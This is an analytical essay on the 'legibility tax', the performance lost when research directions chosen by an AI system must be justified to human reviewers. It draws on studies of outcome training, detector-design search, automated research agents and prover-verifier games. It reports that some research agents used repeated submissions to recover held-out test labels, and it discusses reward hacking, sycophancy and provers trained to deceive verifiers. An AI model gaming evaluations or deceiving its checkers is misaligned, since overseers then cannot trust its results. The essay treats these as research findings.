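# The Legibility Tax on Research Directions Chosen by AI

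## Outcome-trained research judgment and the demand for reasons

Suppose a laboratory can fund only one of a hundred ideas. It asks an AI system to rank them, and the system puts idea 41 first. The reviewers read the reasons that come with the ranking and find none that would have led them to choose idea 41 themselves. They can fund it anyway because the system's earlier picks did well, or they can fund an idea whose case they understand.

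A laboratory could adopt an *explanation requirement*, a rule that it will pursue a research direction only if the justification satisfies a human reviewer or a checking program that people trust. If the system's picks are better than the ones reviewers would accept, the rule lowers the laboratory's performance. The *legibility tax* is the performance a laboratory loses by requiring outputs that people can follow, compared with using the same system without that requirement. Its size depends on how the system acquired its judgment and on what reviewers do when an explanation fails.

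### Learning from how research turned out

Since budgets are limited, approving one research proposal usually means dropping another. Approval also commits money, equipment and often years of work before any result exists, so the reviewer is making a forecast. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, call skill at this "taste", meaning the ability to judge and propose ideas that will have long-term impact.

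Developers can try to give a model research judgment by training it to imitate experts, using their ratings or written reviews. They can also use *outcome training*, in which they show the model what researchers knew at the start, let it choose, and reward it according to what happened later, without using any expert's reasoning. A model that imitates experts will probably inherit most of their blind spots, whereas one trained on outcomes could in principle learn regularities that no expert has noticed. For the same reason, the outcome-trained model could end up with preferences that no expert can put into words.

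Several records can stand in for "what happened". Citation counts are the easiest to collect, since they exist for millions of papers. The tier of the journal that published a finished study reflects the judgment of its editors and referees. For a machine-learning method, developers can use its score on a benchmark, a standard test with a fixed scoring rule. If someone can build or simulate a design, they can measure how much it improves on the best earlier one. Citations and journal tiers are still human opinion, collected late and from many people, while benchmark scores and measured gains depend much less on what anyone thinks of the idea.

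From 2.1 million preprints published through 2024, Tong and colleagues built 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. A language model read the two titles and abstracts, wrote out some reasoning and chose a paper. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward, giving it 1 for choosing the more cited paper and 0 otherwise. A model that learns to write out reasoning before its verdict is called a *reasoning judge*, and one that learns to give the verdict alone is called a *direct judge*.

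On 1,000 test pairs, the accuracy of Qwen3-30B, the larger of their two main models, rose from 69.7% to 82.7%. A correct answer counted only if the model repeated it with the two papers in the opposite order, so random guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a strong general model without this training, scored 81.6%. Accuracy also rose on papers from 2025, after the training data ended (71.7% to 83.1%), and when the target was conference referees' scores instead of citations (76.8% to 88.5%). Training on computer science papers alone still raised accuracy in physics from 64.4% to 70.9%.

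The two main models still gained between 8.3 and 11.8 percentage points on pairs of papers linked to the same faculty member and on pairs with closely similar topics, which makes it less likely that they had learned only which groups and topics attract citations. Tong and colleagues then used a trained judge to provide the reward for a second model, which proposes follow-up ideas to a given paper. The larger version of this second model beat its untrained counterpart in 81.5% of comparisons, but three other language models judged those comparisons, and nobody carried out any of the ideas.

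Tong and colleagues compared their judge with other models but not with people, which is the important gap for the question of a legibility tax. They established that citation records contain a good deal of usable information that general training had not given these models, but not that outcome training beats expert reviewers.

### What legibility is, and where the tax got its name

An output is *legible* to the extent that a person, or a weaker model, can follow it and spot its errors. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, a study from OpenAI, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) define this more exactly using a *prover*, a stronger model that produces a solution, and a *verifier*, a weaker model that judges whether the solution is correct. Their definition requires *completeness*, meaning that the prover gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them, and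 *soundness*, meaning that the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, including those from a prover that is trying to fool it. Real models and people meet these conditions only approximately.

The second condition separates legibility from persuasiveness. A fluent case for a bad idea is persuasive if reviewers accept it, but it is not sound. Kirchner and colleagues also distinguish legibility from explainability, which concerns how the system reached its answer. A proof can be easy to check even if the system found it in a different way.

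These definitions suit mathematics, where a solution is already right or wrong when the verifier reads it. A research direction has no answer yet, so a reviewer can check little more than whether the stated reasons are true and whether they make success likely. A good forecast may rest on many weak cues that each look unimpressive in writing, so completeness is likely to be the harder condition to meet.

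The word "tax" comes from an older phrase. An *alignment tax* is the additional cost of making an AI system safe; according to *pop culture alignment research and taxes*, the idea came from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano popularised the term. In 2022 Jan Leike, who then worked on alignment at OpenAI, divided it into three in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (2022):

- A *performance tax* is a drop in capability compared with an unaligned baseline. Leike suggests measuring it by the extra computation that the aligned model needs to get back to the baseline's level. If it must always produce two answers and keep the better one, the tax is 100%.
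- A *development tax* is the effort and expense of aligning the model, such as researchers' time, computing costs and payments to people who give feedback.
- A *time-to-deployment tax* is the wall-clock time between having a pretrained model and having one that is aligned well enough to release.

The phrase "legibility tax" does not appear in the post. Kirchner and colleagues, including Leike, used it two years later and cited him for it. They applied it to an accuracy gap they measured on grade-school mathematics, where a model trained to give checkable solutions was less accurate than one trained only to be correct. Kim and Lee (2026) use it in the same sense in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. In Leike's scheme this is a performance tax. Requiring explanations would also bring some of the other two taxes, since somebody has to write the explanations and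 somebody has to read them while the project waits.

Leike thought performance taxes were more serious in some settings than in others. In a competitive market, even a 10% tax might be prohibitive. AI systems doing alignment research do not compete for customers, so he estimated that a tenfold or even hundredfold tax could be acceptable there. In his example, alignment work that costs 1% as much as developing the new system would still cost only 11% as much after a 1,000% tax.

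That reasoning assumes that more money and computation can recover the lost performance, which is only partly plausible for research directions. A system that chooses somewhat worse when it has to reason readably might compensate by considering more candidates. But if reviewers reject idea 41, more computation produces more explanations of idea 41, and the one they finally accept may simply be the most persuasive.

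### Three premises

The case that an explanation requirement would be costly rests on three claims.

1. Outcome training finds better research directions than people do.
2. Nobody, the system included, can justify some of these directions convincingly in advance.
3. Under an explanation requirement, reviewers would turn those directions down and pursue worse ones.

All three conditions have to hold. If the first fails, there is nothing to lose, and if the second fails, the requirement only adds the effort of writing the explanations.

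The usual support for the first two is an analogy with chess. Carter (2026), a computational biologist, points out in his essay *The Legibility Problem* that players trust chess engines whose moves they cannot fully understand, because the engines are plainly stronger. For a time, people and engines did best together. In a 2005 tournament, two amateurs with three ordinary computers beat grandmasters and supercomputers. Carter says that period ended with AlphaZero, which taught itself chess in 2017, and that a human partner has added nothing since. He expects AI-driven science to go the same way, and concludes that if we want breakthroughs from it, "some loss of legibility may be inevitable".

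Carter himself notes that a chess engine is bound by fixed rules, while a scientific advance may change the concepts in which people describe the problem. The difference in track records seems more damaging to the first premise. Players trust engines because engines have played an enormous number of games, each of which ended within hours with an undisputed result. A research direction may take years and end ambiguously. People would need a comparable record before they could trust a system's research picks as players trust an engine.

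Kirchner and colleagues illustrate the second premise with face recognition. People recognise faces easily but find it hard to say in words why a particular face belongs to a particular person, so accurate judgment is evidently possible without communicable reasons. Carter's example is metformin, a diabetes drug that patients have taken for over 70 years although nobody fully understands how it works. This is weaker support than it may seem, because doctors accept metformin for its results, and as Carter says, it emerged through a long chain of human experiments, from herbal medicine to clinical trials. The example illustrates that people will do without a known mechanism once they have outcomes, but the second premise concerns the period before any outcomes exist.

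A failed explanation does not prove that no good one exists. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that their measurement may be too pessimistic, because they used a single text both to work out the answer and to present it. Carter also leaves room for better explanations, since he wants systems built specifically to explain what other systems find. He holds that people cannot deploy discoveries they cannot interpret, because a therapy or a material has to pass through laboratories, clinics and regulators.

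### Worse choices and refused choices

The third premise is about reviewers. The word "tax" covers two different losses. The *accuracy loss* arises because a system that has to reason in a form people can follow may choose worse. The *rejection loss* arises because reviewers turn down good choices whose explanations do not persuade them.

Suppose a laboratory funds ten projects and scores each by an agreed measure of value. When the system chooses freely, its picks are worth 10 on average. When its reasoning must be readable, they are worth 9, so the accuracy cost is 1. Reviewers then accept seven of the ten picks and replace the other three with their own ideas, worth 5 each. If the three rejected picks were as good as the rest, each rejection loses 4, so the rejection cost averaged over all ten projects is 1.2. The total tax is 2.2.

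In general, write V₀ for the average value of the free choices, V₁ for the average value of the readable ones, *a* for the share that reviewers accept, R for the average value of the picks they refuse, and F for the average value of what they fund instead. Then

tax = (V₀ − V₁) + (1 − *a*)(R − F).

The first term is the loss from lower accuracy and the second is the loss from rejected picks. Either can be negative. Writing out intermediate steps often makes a language model more accurate, in which case V₁ exceeds V₀. And if the picks that reviewers refuse tend to be the system's mistakes, worth 3 each instead of 9, the rejection term becomes −0.6 and the total tax falls to 0.4. Whether the third premise holds depends on R, that is, on whether unconvincing picks are good ones that are hard to explain or just bad ones. A laboratory has to fund some refused picks to find out which they are.

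The two losses also call for different remedies. Letting the system choose first and explain afterwards might restore the lost accuracy without reducing the number of good directions that reviewers reject. That number falls only if the explanations improve, the reviewers get better at reading them, or the laboratory sometimes waives the rule.

The acceptance rate *a* probably also depends a good deal on who the reviewers are. *TIGER* (Gu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained models on opinions instead of outcomes. It had two PhD researchers and three language models each rate 2,000 research ideas, then fitted a separate model to each rater. The model fitted to one of the PhD researchers ordered pairs of ideas as that researcher did 80.0% of the time. The model fitted to Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the language models, matched the same researcher on 45.8% of pairs, no better than guessing. These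 ratings measure how much a rater likes an idea, not whether an explanation convinced them, so they are only indirect evidence about *a*.

Refusals may also fall more heavily on some subjects than on others. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, makes a similar argument about safety problems rather than AI-generated proposals. He argues that company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy a system while obvious safety problems remain open, but may deploy it despite problems that are obscure or sit in a common blind spot. Dai concludes that solving only the obvious problems can do harm, because it brings deployment forward while the obscure ones remain, and that making an obscure problem understandable is almost as good as solving it. He adds that researchers and funders are likely to miss the same problems that leaders do, and so neglect them.

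Several readers disputed the assumption that leaders hold back even for problems they understand. Dai also reports a counterargument, which he attributes to Christiano, that work on an obvious problem is sometimes a prerequisite for work on an obscure one. The point about funders does not depend on the assumption about leaders. If that point is right, requiring explanations shifts the whole portfolio towards subjects that reviewers already find easy to think about, and value is lost in the subjects they neglect. In a follow-up, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), Dai doubts that even the greatest plausible effort could make every such problem on his list clear to the relevant people, though he hopes that future AI advisors might grasp them.

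### Why overseers ask for reasons

Despite these drawbacks, explanations can help build trust. Kirchner and colleagues compare the practice of requiring them with the courts, where society asks judges to explain and support their decisions in written opinions for the same reason. Explanations can also help show when trust is misplaced. Tong and colleagues print a sample of their AI judge's reasoning in which it favours a paper partly for its topic's staying power and likely "citation momentum". A reviewer can see from this that the system is forecasting popularity, which a ranking alone would not have shown.

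The philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two kinds of evaluation in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). A reader can judge the accuracy of a string theory textbook by studying its claims, which is *output-focused* evaluation, or by looking into the professors' reputation and the quality of the peer review, which is *process-focused*. Most real judgments mix the two. Funding idea 41 on the system's record is process-focused, while requiring an explanation relies mainly on evaluating the output.

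Carlsmith's example of the mixture is a police investigator who believes Bob's alibi because it is detailed and consistent. The inference works only because Bob probably could not invent such a story. If Bob were a superintelligence, the same detail would prove very little. Similarly, a convincing justification for a research proposal is good evidence when the system that wrote it could not easily have written one for a bad idea, and the evidence weakens as systems become better at argument.

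He lists three ways evaluation can go wrong even when the AI is not working against its overseers: sycophancy, where its output appeals to the evaluator's biases; reward hacking, where it gets a good score by cheating; and cluelessness, where the evaluator cannot tell what to think. Idea 41 leaves its reviewers clueless. Asking for reasons may help with cluelessness and expose some reward hacking, but it invites sycophancy if developers then train the system on whether the reviewers were satisfied. To guard against a related problem, Gu and colleagues had another model reword each idea neutrally before they scored it, so that persuasive wording alone would not raise the score.

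Evaluators depend on reasons more in some fields than in others. In what Carlsmith calls "number-go-up" work, they can check whether a metric improved. In normal science, they can rely on experiments and mathematics. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or futurism, they can do little except think the question through, and Carlsmith considers humanity's record of agreement there much weaker. The stakes also differ. A team can try again after a bad choice wrecks a training run, but it may not get a second attempt if the argument that a powerful AI system is safe has a critical flaw.

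*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that nobody can directly measure the alignment of a sufficiently advanced AI, because nobody can safely put it in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens. Researchers rely on proxies such as honesty tests, and then judge how much the proxies matter. Their evidence is also correlated, since studies share assumptions and AI research agents share the same weights, so ten agreeing results may provide much less evidence than ten independent ones. Outcome training has little to train on in alignment research, because nobody can observe the outcome that matters, and a model rewarded on the proxies learns to pick projects that do well on them.

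A system might still transfer good judgment from fields where outcomes can be observed. Carlsmith suggests a way to test this. If evaluators can grade physics problems at difficulty levels one and two but not three, they can train a model on level one and test it on level two, which gives them some evidence about how it will do on level three. He adds that the method does not work on a system that deliberately manipulates the evidence about how it will behave.

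## Search scored only on results: detector designs and AI research agents

In some fields, a program can test choices quickly enough to find good ones by trial and error. A simulator can calculate how well an instrument would work before anyone builds it, and a small language model takes only hours to train. Researchers have run searches in both settings that score choices only on their results. The first two premises require that some choices beat people's own even though nobody can justify them in advance, and these searches are a good place to look for such choices.

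An *unexpected* choice is one that experts would not have proposed, or would have rejected at first sight. An *unexplainable* choice is one that experts still cannot justify persuasively after serious work. The difference matters for rejection because requiring an explanation blocks an unexplainable choice permanently, but only delays an unexpected one, provided somebody is willing to explain it. But people are seldom willing to spend months on a proposal that looks absurd.

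### Detector layouts that no physicist had drawn

Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time caused by violent events such as the collision of two black holes. The LIGO detectors in the United States measure them by sending laser light down and back along two perpendicular four-kilometre arms. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton. Physicists designed the layouts of LIGO and its planned successor, LIGO Voyager, and used computers mainly to tune the settings. In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari let a program choose the layout as well.

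A layout specifies which mirrors and beamsplitters (partly reflecting mirrors that divide a beam) go where. The team estimates that ten such elements allow more than 100 million layouts, each with its own continuous settings, such as reflectivities and distances. No program could try them all, so the team built a single large template, a grid of cells that each have four mirrors around either a beamsplitter or a device that routes light according to its direction. Every mirror has an adjustable transmission, and a mirror that lets all the light through is in effect absent. Standard optimisation methods can therefore change the layout by changing numbers, up to 463 for a five-by-five grid.

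For any setting of the numbers, a physics simulator calculates how small a distortion of space the detector could pick out from the noise. The score averages the logarithm of this sensitivity over 100 frequencies in a target band, with penalties for layouts that send too much laser power through an optical element or onto the light detectors. Nothing in it rewards symmetry, simplicity or resemblance to an existing instrument. (With fewer frequencies, the program produced designs with narrow resonances at exactly the frequencies that counted.)

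The search program, Urania, kept a pool of thousands of candidate designs and ran 1,000 optimisations in parallel. It tended to pick the better candidates for further improvement, and it deleted elements that made no difference. The search took about 1.5 million hours of processor time. Urania is a fair test of what optimising for results alone can find, although it is not an outcome-trained model in the sense of the previous section, because it learns no general judgment that it could apply to a new instrument.

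The human baseline was strong. The team re-optimised more than 50 parameters of the Voyager design for each frequency band, so that a new design could outperform it only by having a better layout. The table gives the largest sensitivity improvement the team found in each band.

| Target | Frequency band | Designs that beat the baseline | Largest gain over re-optimised Voyager | Largest gain over original Voyager |
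|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadband | 20–5,000 Hz | 7 | 4.2 times | 6.8 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 10 | 2.2 times | 9.5 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 3 | 4.0 times | 5.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 39 | 5.3 times | 9.0 times |

Krenn and colleagues give the total as 50, but their breakdown adds up to 59. The gains are smaller when averaged over a whole band, at 1.6 times for the best supernova design and 4.1 times for the best post-merger design. The number of events within reach grows with the cube of the sensitivity, so the post-merger figure still implies almost 70 times as many. *Generative Optical Design*, a later account from Caltech Experimental Gravity, which was part of the collaboration, puts the increase in observable volume at about 50 times.

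So the first premise holds here, at least inside the simulator. People had also tried hard to design LIGO well. Aephraim Steinberg, a quantum optics expert at the University of Toronto, says in Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work* that thousands of people have been thinking deeply about it for 40 years.

### Would an expert have refused them?

Rana Adhikari, one of the three researchers, had led the team that optimised LIGO in the mid-2000s, so he was well qualified to judge the designs. He told Quanta Magazine that people could not really comprehend the early outputs, which had no sense of symmetry or beauty. He was still baffled after the team cleaned them up. He said that if his students had brought him the design, he would have answered, "No, no, that's ridiculous."

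This is the best evidence in these studies that a competent reviewer would have rejected a winning choice beforehand. It is one person's recollection after he had seen the score, so it can hardly show how often such rejections would happen. But it is more credible because he is admitting that his own judgment would have been wrong.

He and his colleagues then needed months to work out why the design performed well. The program had added a three-kilometre ring between the main interferometer and the detector, and light circulated in the ring before leaving. Adhikari's team realised that the design probably relied on principles for reducing quantum noise that Russian physicists had identified decades earlier but nobody had pursued experimentally. The preprint describes a broadband design, which seems to be the same one, in which a three-kilometre cavity filters the outgoing signal much as in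 a known proposal called variational readout. The design's new feature is that it returns a little of the light to the interferometer, which improves sensitivity around 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4.

That makes the design unexpected but explainable. Most of the explanation was already in the literature, though no one had thought to look for it there. The physicists spent months on the puzzle after the design's simulator score showed that there was something to explain. A panel that saw the layout without its score would have had little reason to make the effort, and a rule requiring the explanation first would probably have excluded the design.

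Krenn and colleagues explain two other designs in similar detail. In the supernova design, the pressure of the light moves mirrors that weigh only ten grams. This amplifies the signal about a thousandfold while raising the quantum noise only slightly, and it generalises a known effect, the optical spring. They call the post-merger design the most unintuitive of the three. To get a simpler version, they gave up half of its sensitivity, which by the cube rule reduces the observable volume by about seven-eighths.

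This loss is the closest thing in the study to a measured legibility tax, but it would be wrong to attribute all of it to legibility. The team simplified its designs partly to make them practical to build, which would matter even to a physicist who did not care why they worked. Caltech Experimental Gravity reports that the hand-simplified designs keep most of the improvement, which is hard to reconcile with a halving for the post-merger design.

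*AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, an announcement from Krenn's own institute, the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, says the researchers recognised numerous known techniques in the solutions, but many of the tricks are "still completely alien" to them. The team has published all the designs so that other physicists can study them. Nobody has reported working for months on one of these designs and giving up. Some may be unexplainable, but we can't distinguish those from designs that nobody has yet examined closely using the published record.

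### What the simulator left out

Reviewers who rejected the designs would have had some justification, because the score covered quantum noise and laser noise but not the thermal jitter of the mirror coatings. When the team calculated this thermal noise for the simplified designs, it was unacceptably high in those with very short cavities. The researchers then raised the minimum cavity length from 10 centimetres to 5 metres and optimised again. They say the broadband design needs better mirror coatings than today's to deliver its full advantage at low frequencies.

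Caltech Experimental Gravity is more optimistic and reports that thermal noise stays below quantum noise in all three explained designs. It lists effects that the model still omits, including thermal motion in the mirror suspensions, fluctuations in local gravity and noise from keeping everything aligned. Adding them may change which layout is best. Nobody has built any of these detectors, so their superiority is a careful prediction.

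Requiring an explanation could help here, apart from any value it has for persuasion. A physicist who has to say why a layout works will naturally ask what limits it, which leads to the noise that the score ignored. Klimesch, in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, describes AI-based design as complementary to human design, with different biases from those of experts. That seems fair, since physicists overlooked the layouts and Urania could not detect a problem that nobody had put into its score.

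In a smaller project, Krenn's group used a related program to redesign entanglement swapping, an experiment that links two particles of light that have never met. Anton Zeilinger and his colleagues had proposed the standard version in the early 1990s. The program's layout looked nothing like it, and Krenn told Quanta Magazine he was "convinced that it must be wrong", but the group's mathematical analysis confirmed that it would work. The new layout was simpler than Zeilinger's and borrowed from a separate area of optics. In December 2024 a team led by Xiao-Song Ma at Nanjing University reported that it had built the experiment successfully.

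Krenn at first rejected the design, but an ordinary calculation that any specialist could follow showed he was wrong. The design was legible all along in Kirchner and colleagues' sense, because its correctness could be checked however strange its origin.

### Agents that propose and test their own ideas

Optical simulators have been refined for decades, but research questions about AI seldom come with a ready-made score. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) uses one that does, *weak-to-strong supervision*. A weak model labels training examples, often wrongly, and a stronger model has to learn the task from those labels. The problem stands in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Carlsmith calls this kind of work "number-go-up".

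The number is the *performance gap recovered*, or PGR:

PGR = (student's performance − weak teacher's performance) / (performance of a student trained on correct labels − weak teacher's performance).

If the teacher is right 60% of the time and a student trained on correct labels is right 80% of the time, a student trained on the teacher's labels that reaches 75% has a PGR of 0.75. A score of 0 means that the student is no more accurate than its teacher, and 1 means that it matches the student trained on correct labels. The main task was to judge which of two chat replies people had preferred. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, small enough for each training run to take less than two hours.

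Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel. Each started from a different, loosely worded research direction and had its own isolated computing environment with the correct labels removed. The agents formed hypotheses, wrote code, trained models, studied the results and submitted predictions to a remote service, which returned the PGR. They posted findings on a shared forum and exchanged code. The researchers imposed no workflow, because in early trials a fixed sequence of steps had made the agents perform worse.

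After five days and 800 total agent-hours, the agents' best PGR was 0.97. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier papers and reached 0.23. The agents' work cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the agents outperform human researchers, which is somewhat stronger than the comparison supports. The two people tuned published methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had many more hours. The agents could also submit as often as they liked, so the held-out test set in effect became a practice set, and some agents used the scores to recover test labels. How well the ideas transfer to new settings is therefore better evidence than the 0.97.

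The results on transfer are mixed. The researchers tried two of the ideas on mathematics and coding tasks, allowing changes to the numerical settings but not to the method. The top-scoring idea worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on code because it relied on the student's untrained guesses, which are much weaker on code. The researchers also tried one of the better ideas on a larger model, Sonnet 4.0, with Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a percentage point, within the noise. They suspect that they extracted the model's preferences poorly, having tried only one way of doing so. They also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were found on.

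### Doubted beforehand, readable afterwards

Wen and colleagues report that the agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If so, a panel of these researchers would have rejected some good work. We can't tell how much, because Wen and colleagues do not list the directions or report any predictions written down beforehand. Assigning varied directions seems to have helped. Agents that each began with a different direction reached higher scores, and did so faster, than agents without assigned directions, which soon settled on a few approaches such as training the student on its own predictions.

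The researchers describe most of the winning ideas as intuitive and simple, and call a few of them alien. Their example of an alien idea is Overlap Density, which scored 0.75. It keeps only the half of the training examples that look most trustworthy, and it judges this by four signals:

- whether the weak teacher's label is predictable from the student's own internal representation of the example;
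- whether the examples that the student represents most similarly carry the same label;
- whether the example lies in a well-populated region of that representation;
- whether the teacher was moderately unsure, on the grounds that great confidence suggests a shortcut and great doubt suggests noise.

The student then trains on what is left. The method keeps a label when it fits the way the stronger model already groups things. A person may well not have thought of this combination, but it can be explained in a paragraph, so even the researchers' own example of a strange idea is unexpected rather than hard to understand. The methods' complexity rose with the score at first, then levelled off while the score kept rising.

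A requirement to explain only why a method might help would have let Overlap Density through. A requirement to explain why a method should beat its rivals might have stopped nearly everything, because plausible reasons were a poor guide to which ideas would win. In preliminary runs, the team asked Claude to write a large pool of specific ideas in advance and had the agents work from that. The results were much worse, partly because many ideas that sounded principled did not work in practice, and agents without the list would have dropped them after an early failure. The team did not repeat this test at full scale. If the result holds up, reasons given before any experiment are weak evidence for or against an idea, and a reviewer who relies on them will approve some ideas that fail and refuse some that would have succeeded.

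Wen and colleagues report that, for now, people can understand the agents' ideas and check them in far less time than it would have taken to come up with them. They think that if developers optimise only for outcomes, ideas that are hard to verify will eventually appear, and science will become hill-climbing, raising a score without understanding why it rises. As a remedy, they suggest building legibility training into the agents. This is a forecast, and they give no example of an idea they could not check.

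The agents' ideas may be readable for now partly because Opus 4.6 had learned from human writing and the study did not change its weights. The scores only influenced what it tried next, so its ideas were combinations of familiar parts. Urania had not learned from human writing, and its raw designs were disorganized until physicists cleaned them up. If this is right, the risk of unexplainable choices rises with the amount of training on outcomes.

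### A proposer trained on predicted gains

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained the weights of Qwen3.8-27B, an openly available model, to propose improvements to the training recipe of a much smaller language model. Each task fixes the small model's type, size and training budget, and supplies a reference recipe. Qwen receives the task and the results of earlier experiments, then suggests a change to the architecture, the optimiser or the training objective. The gain is the reference recipe's error minus the error after the change.

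Outcome training would ideally use the measured gain as the reward, but that would require a full training run for every proposal. Lin and colleagues estimate that 25,600 proposals would take over a million GPU-hours and cost more than $16 million. They therefore replaced most of the experiments with a predictor, which they call a *research world model*. This is GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, with its weights frozen. It reads a proposal alongside records of real experiments and estimates the gain. The proposer's basic reward is

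*r* = clip(ĝ / τ, −6, 6),

where ĝ is the predicted gain and τ is a typical size of gain for that task, so that tasks with large swings do not dominate. The clipping caps extreme predictions. Proposals that differ from the others in the same batch of eight earn a small bonus. A proposal that repeats an earlier one ranks below every valid proposal, and one that is impossible to implement receives −6.

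A proposer trained against a fixed predictor tends to drift towards whatever the predictor overrates. To prevent this, the team paused training three times to run some of the proposals that the predictor rated most highly, about a hundred in total, and added the results to its records. Including the 100 records it started with, the procedure used 200 real runs for about 24,600 proposals.

Real runs corrected one of the predictor's errors. The predictor initially favoured a change to how much text the model processes per update in NanoChat, one of the model families. It predicted a reward between +0.7 and +1.25, but the real value was about −1.46. In a comparison run without new records, the share of NanoChat proposals containing this change grew from 30% to 79%. In the main run, the team tested seven such proposals, and five made the model worse. The predictor's estimate then turned negative,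 and the share fell to 8%.

Lin and colleagues tested the result with real training runs on tasks the proposer had not seen, with sizes or budgets different from those in training. Gains in the table are averages over four proposals per situation. *Autoregressive* models write text one token at a time, and *diffusion* models fill in masked text. The two use different units, so their columns can't be compared.

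| Proposer | Gain, autoregressive (thousandths of a bit per byte) | Proposals that did harm | Gain, diffusion (hundredths of a nat per token) | Proposals that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, untrained | −7.94 | 70.4% | −4.18 | 59.7% |
| GPT-6-sol | 6.51 | 52.5% | 1.98 | 38.9% |
| GPT-6-sol with 300 real records | 6.15 | 29.6% | 4.94 | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, trained on predicted gains | 17.06 | 39.2% | 7.10 | 7.6% |

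The autoregressive gain cuts the reference error by about 1.3%. Much of it comes from the Qwen3 family. Excluding Qwen3, the trained proposer's average falls to 4.42, compared with 3.09 for the best alternative. On NanoChat, the trained proposer's proposals were slightly harmful on average, and GPT-6-sol with records beat it in all 17 situations. However, when the team retrained the proposer without any Qwen3 records, it still gained 53.72 on Qwen3 tasks, compared with 21.63 for the best alternative, which is evidence that its skill transfers.

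The study also shows that learning directly from a small number of outcomes is hard. Fine-tuning the same model on only the real proposals that had improved on the reference gave an average autoregressive gain of −22.95, far below the untrained model's.

### Precedent as a reason

Like Tong and colleagues, Lin and colleagues compare their system only with other models, so their study does not directly test whether outcome training beats people. No human reviewer judged the proposals, so the study also gives no evidence on whether a panel would have refused the winning ones.

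The winners were unlikely to contain an idea that nobody could state, because people had defined the options. The team wrote a library of known mechanisms, with 40 reviewed entries for autoregressive models. Each entry states a hypothesis, an expected effect and the evidence so far. A proposal can combine entries freely, pick new numerical values and in some places suggest a new variant, but a reader can always see what it changes. A surprise here would be an odd combination of entries or an odd numerical value.

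The study's closest example of an unexplained choice is the use of an optimiser that handles momentum in an unusual way. During training, the share of proposals that used it rose from 7% to 78% for a family called OLMo-3 and fell to zero for NanoChat. Real runs on unseen tasks supported both changes. In OLMo-3, 93% of the proposals with this optimiser improved on the reference. In NanoChat, it made results considerably worse when the untrained model proposed it. Lin and colleagues do not explain why the two families differ, so the reason available to a reviewer is that earlier experiments came out that way.

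Some reviewers would accept that, and others would want a mechanism. The predictor writes down a mechanism for each estimate, along with the past experiments for and against it and the observation that would prove it wrong. But only the predicted number affects the reward, and nobody checked whether the written reasons were accurate or would have convinced anyone. The predictor gave reasons for its mistaken estimates for the NanoChat change as well as for its good estimates.

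Here a reviewer who doubts the reasons can cheaply run the test instead. At the prices Lin and colleagues use, one of their larger test runs, of about 45 GPU-hours, costs roughly $640, probably less than an hour's meeting of a review panel. A detector with kilometre-long arms is too expensive to build as a test, and the months Adhikari's team spent understanding one design cost little compared with building it.

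## Grade-school maths: the accuracy cost of checkable solutions

None of the searches in the previous section rewarded readable reasons, so they cannot show how much worse a system chooses when it has to give them. In July 2024, Kirchner and colleagues measured that loss on grade-school maths, as the difference in accuracy between a model trained only to be correct and one trained to give checkable solutions.

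Their models belonged to the GPT-4 family, two generations older than the GPT-6 model that Lin and colleagues used to predict gains, and today's leading systems solve such problems easily. The exact percentages are therefore mostly of historical interest. The experiment is still useful because it was the first to measure a legibility tax, and its training method is simple enough that we can see what could have caused the tax.

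### The original game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021) had proposed the basic idea three years earlier, in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*. They started from interactive proofs, a concept in the theory of computation in which a powerful but untrusted prover sends messages to a trusted verifier with little computing power. The verifier accepts a claim only if it can check the proof. Anil and colleagues used neural networks for both roles and gave them yes-or-no questions. They rewarded the verifier for answering correctly, and the prover whenever the verifier answered "yes". The prover is therefore rewarded for helping the verifier when the true answer is yes and for deceiving it when the true answer is no.

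Whether a reliable way of checking emerges depends on the order in which the players commit to their strategies and the question appears. If the verifier sees the question before it commits, it can give the right answer and ignore the prover, so it never learns to check anything. If the prover commits before the verifier, its best strategy is to send uninformative messages. If both commit at once, a good protocol is stable, but so is one in which the verifier ignores every message. Anil and colleagues proved that the game works as intended when the verifier commits first and the question comes later, so the verifier needs a rule that holds up against the best attempt to fool it.

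The experiment used small images that each contained a plus sign in one of two colours. The verifier could look at only part of each image, and the prover could direct it to a location. After training, the researchers froze the verifier and kept optimising the prover against it, but the verifier still accepted almost no false claims. A second verifier, trained with a prover that always cooperated, accepted every false claim because its training had never included a dishonest prover.

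### From yes-or-no questions to written solutions

In Kirchner and colleagues' version, the prover writes out a solution that ends in a number, and the verifier reads the problem and the solution and estimates the probability *v* that the answer is right. Completeness means that the helpful prover's solutions are always correct and get *v* = 1. Soundness means that *v* = 0 for every incorrect solution by any prover from the same family of models. The team restricted the provers to one family because they wanted to know whether one system can trust another of a given size and training.

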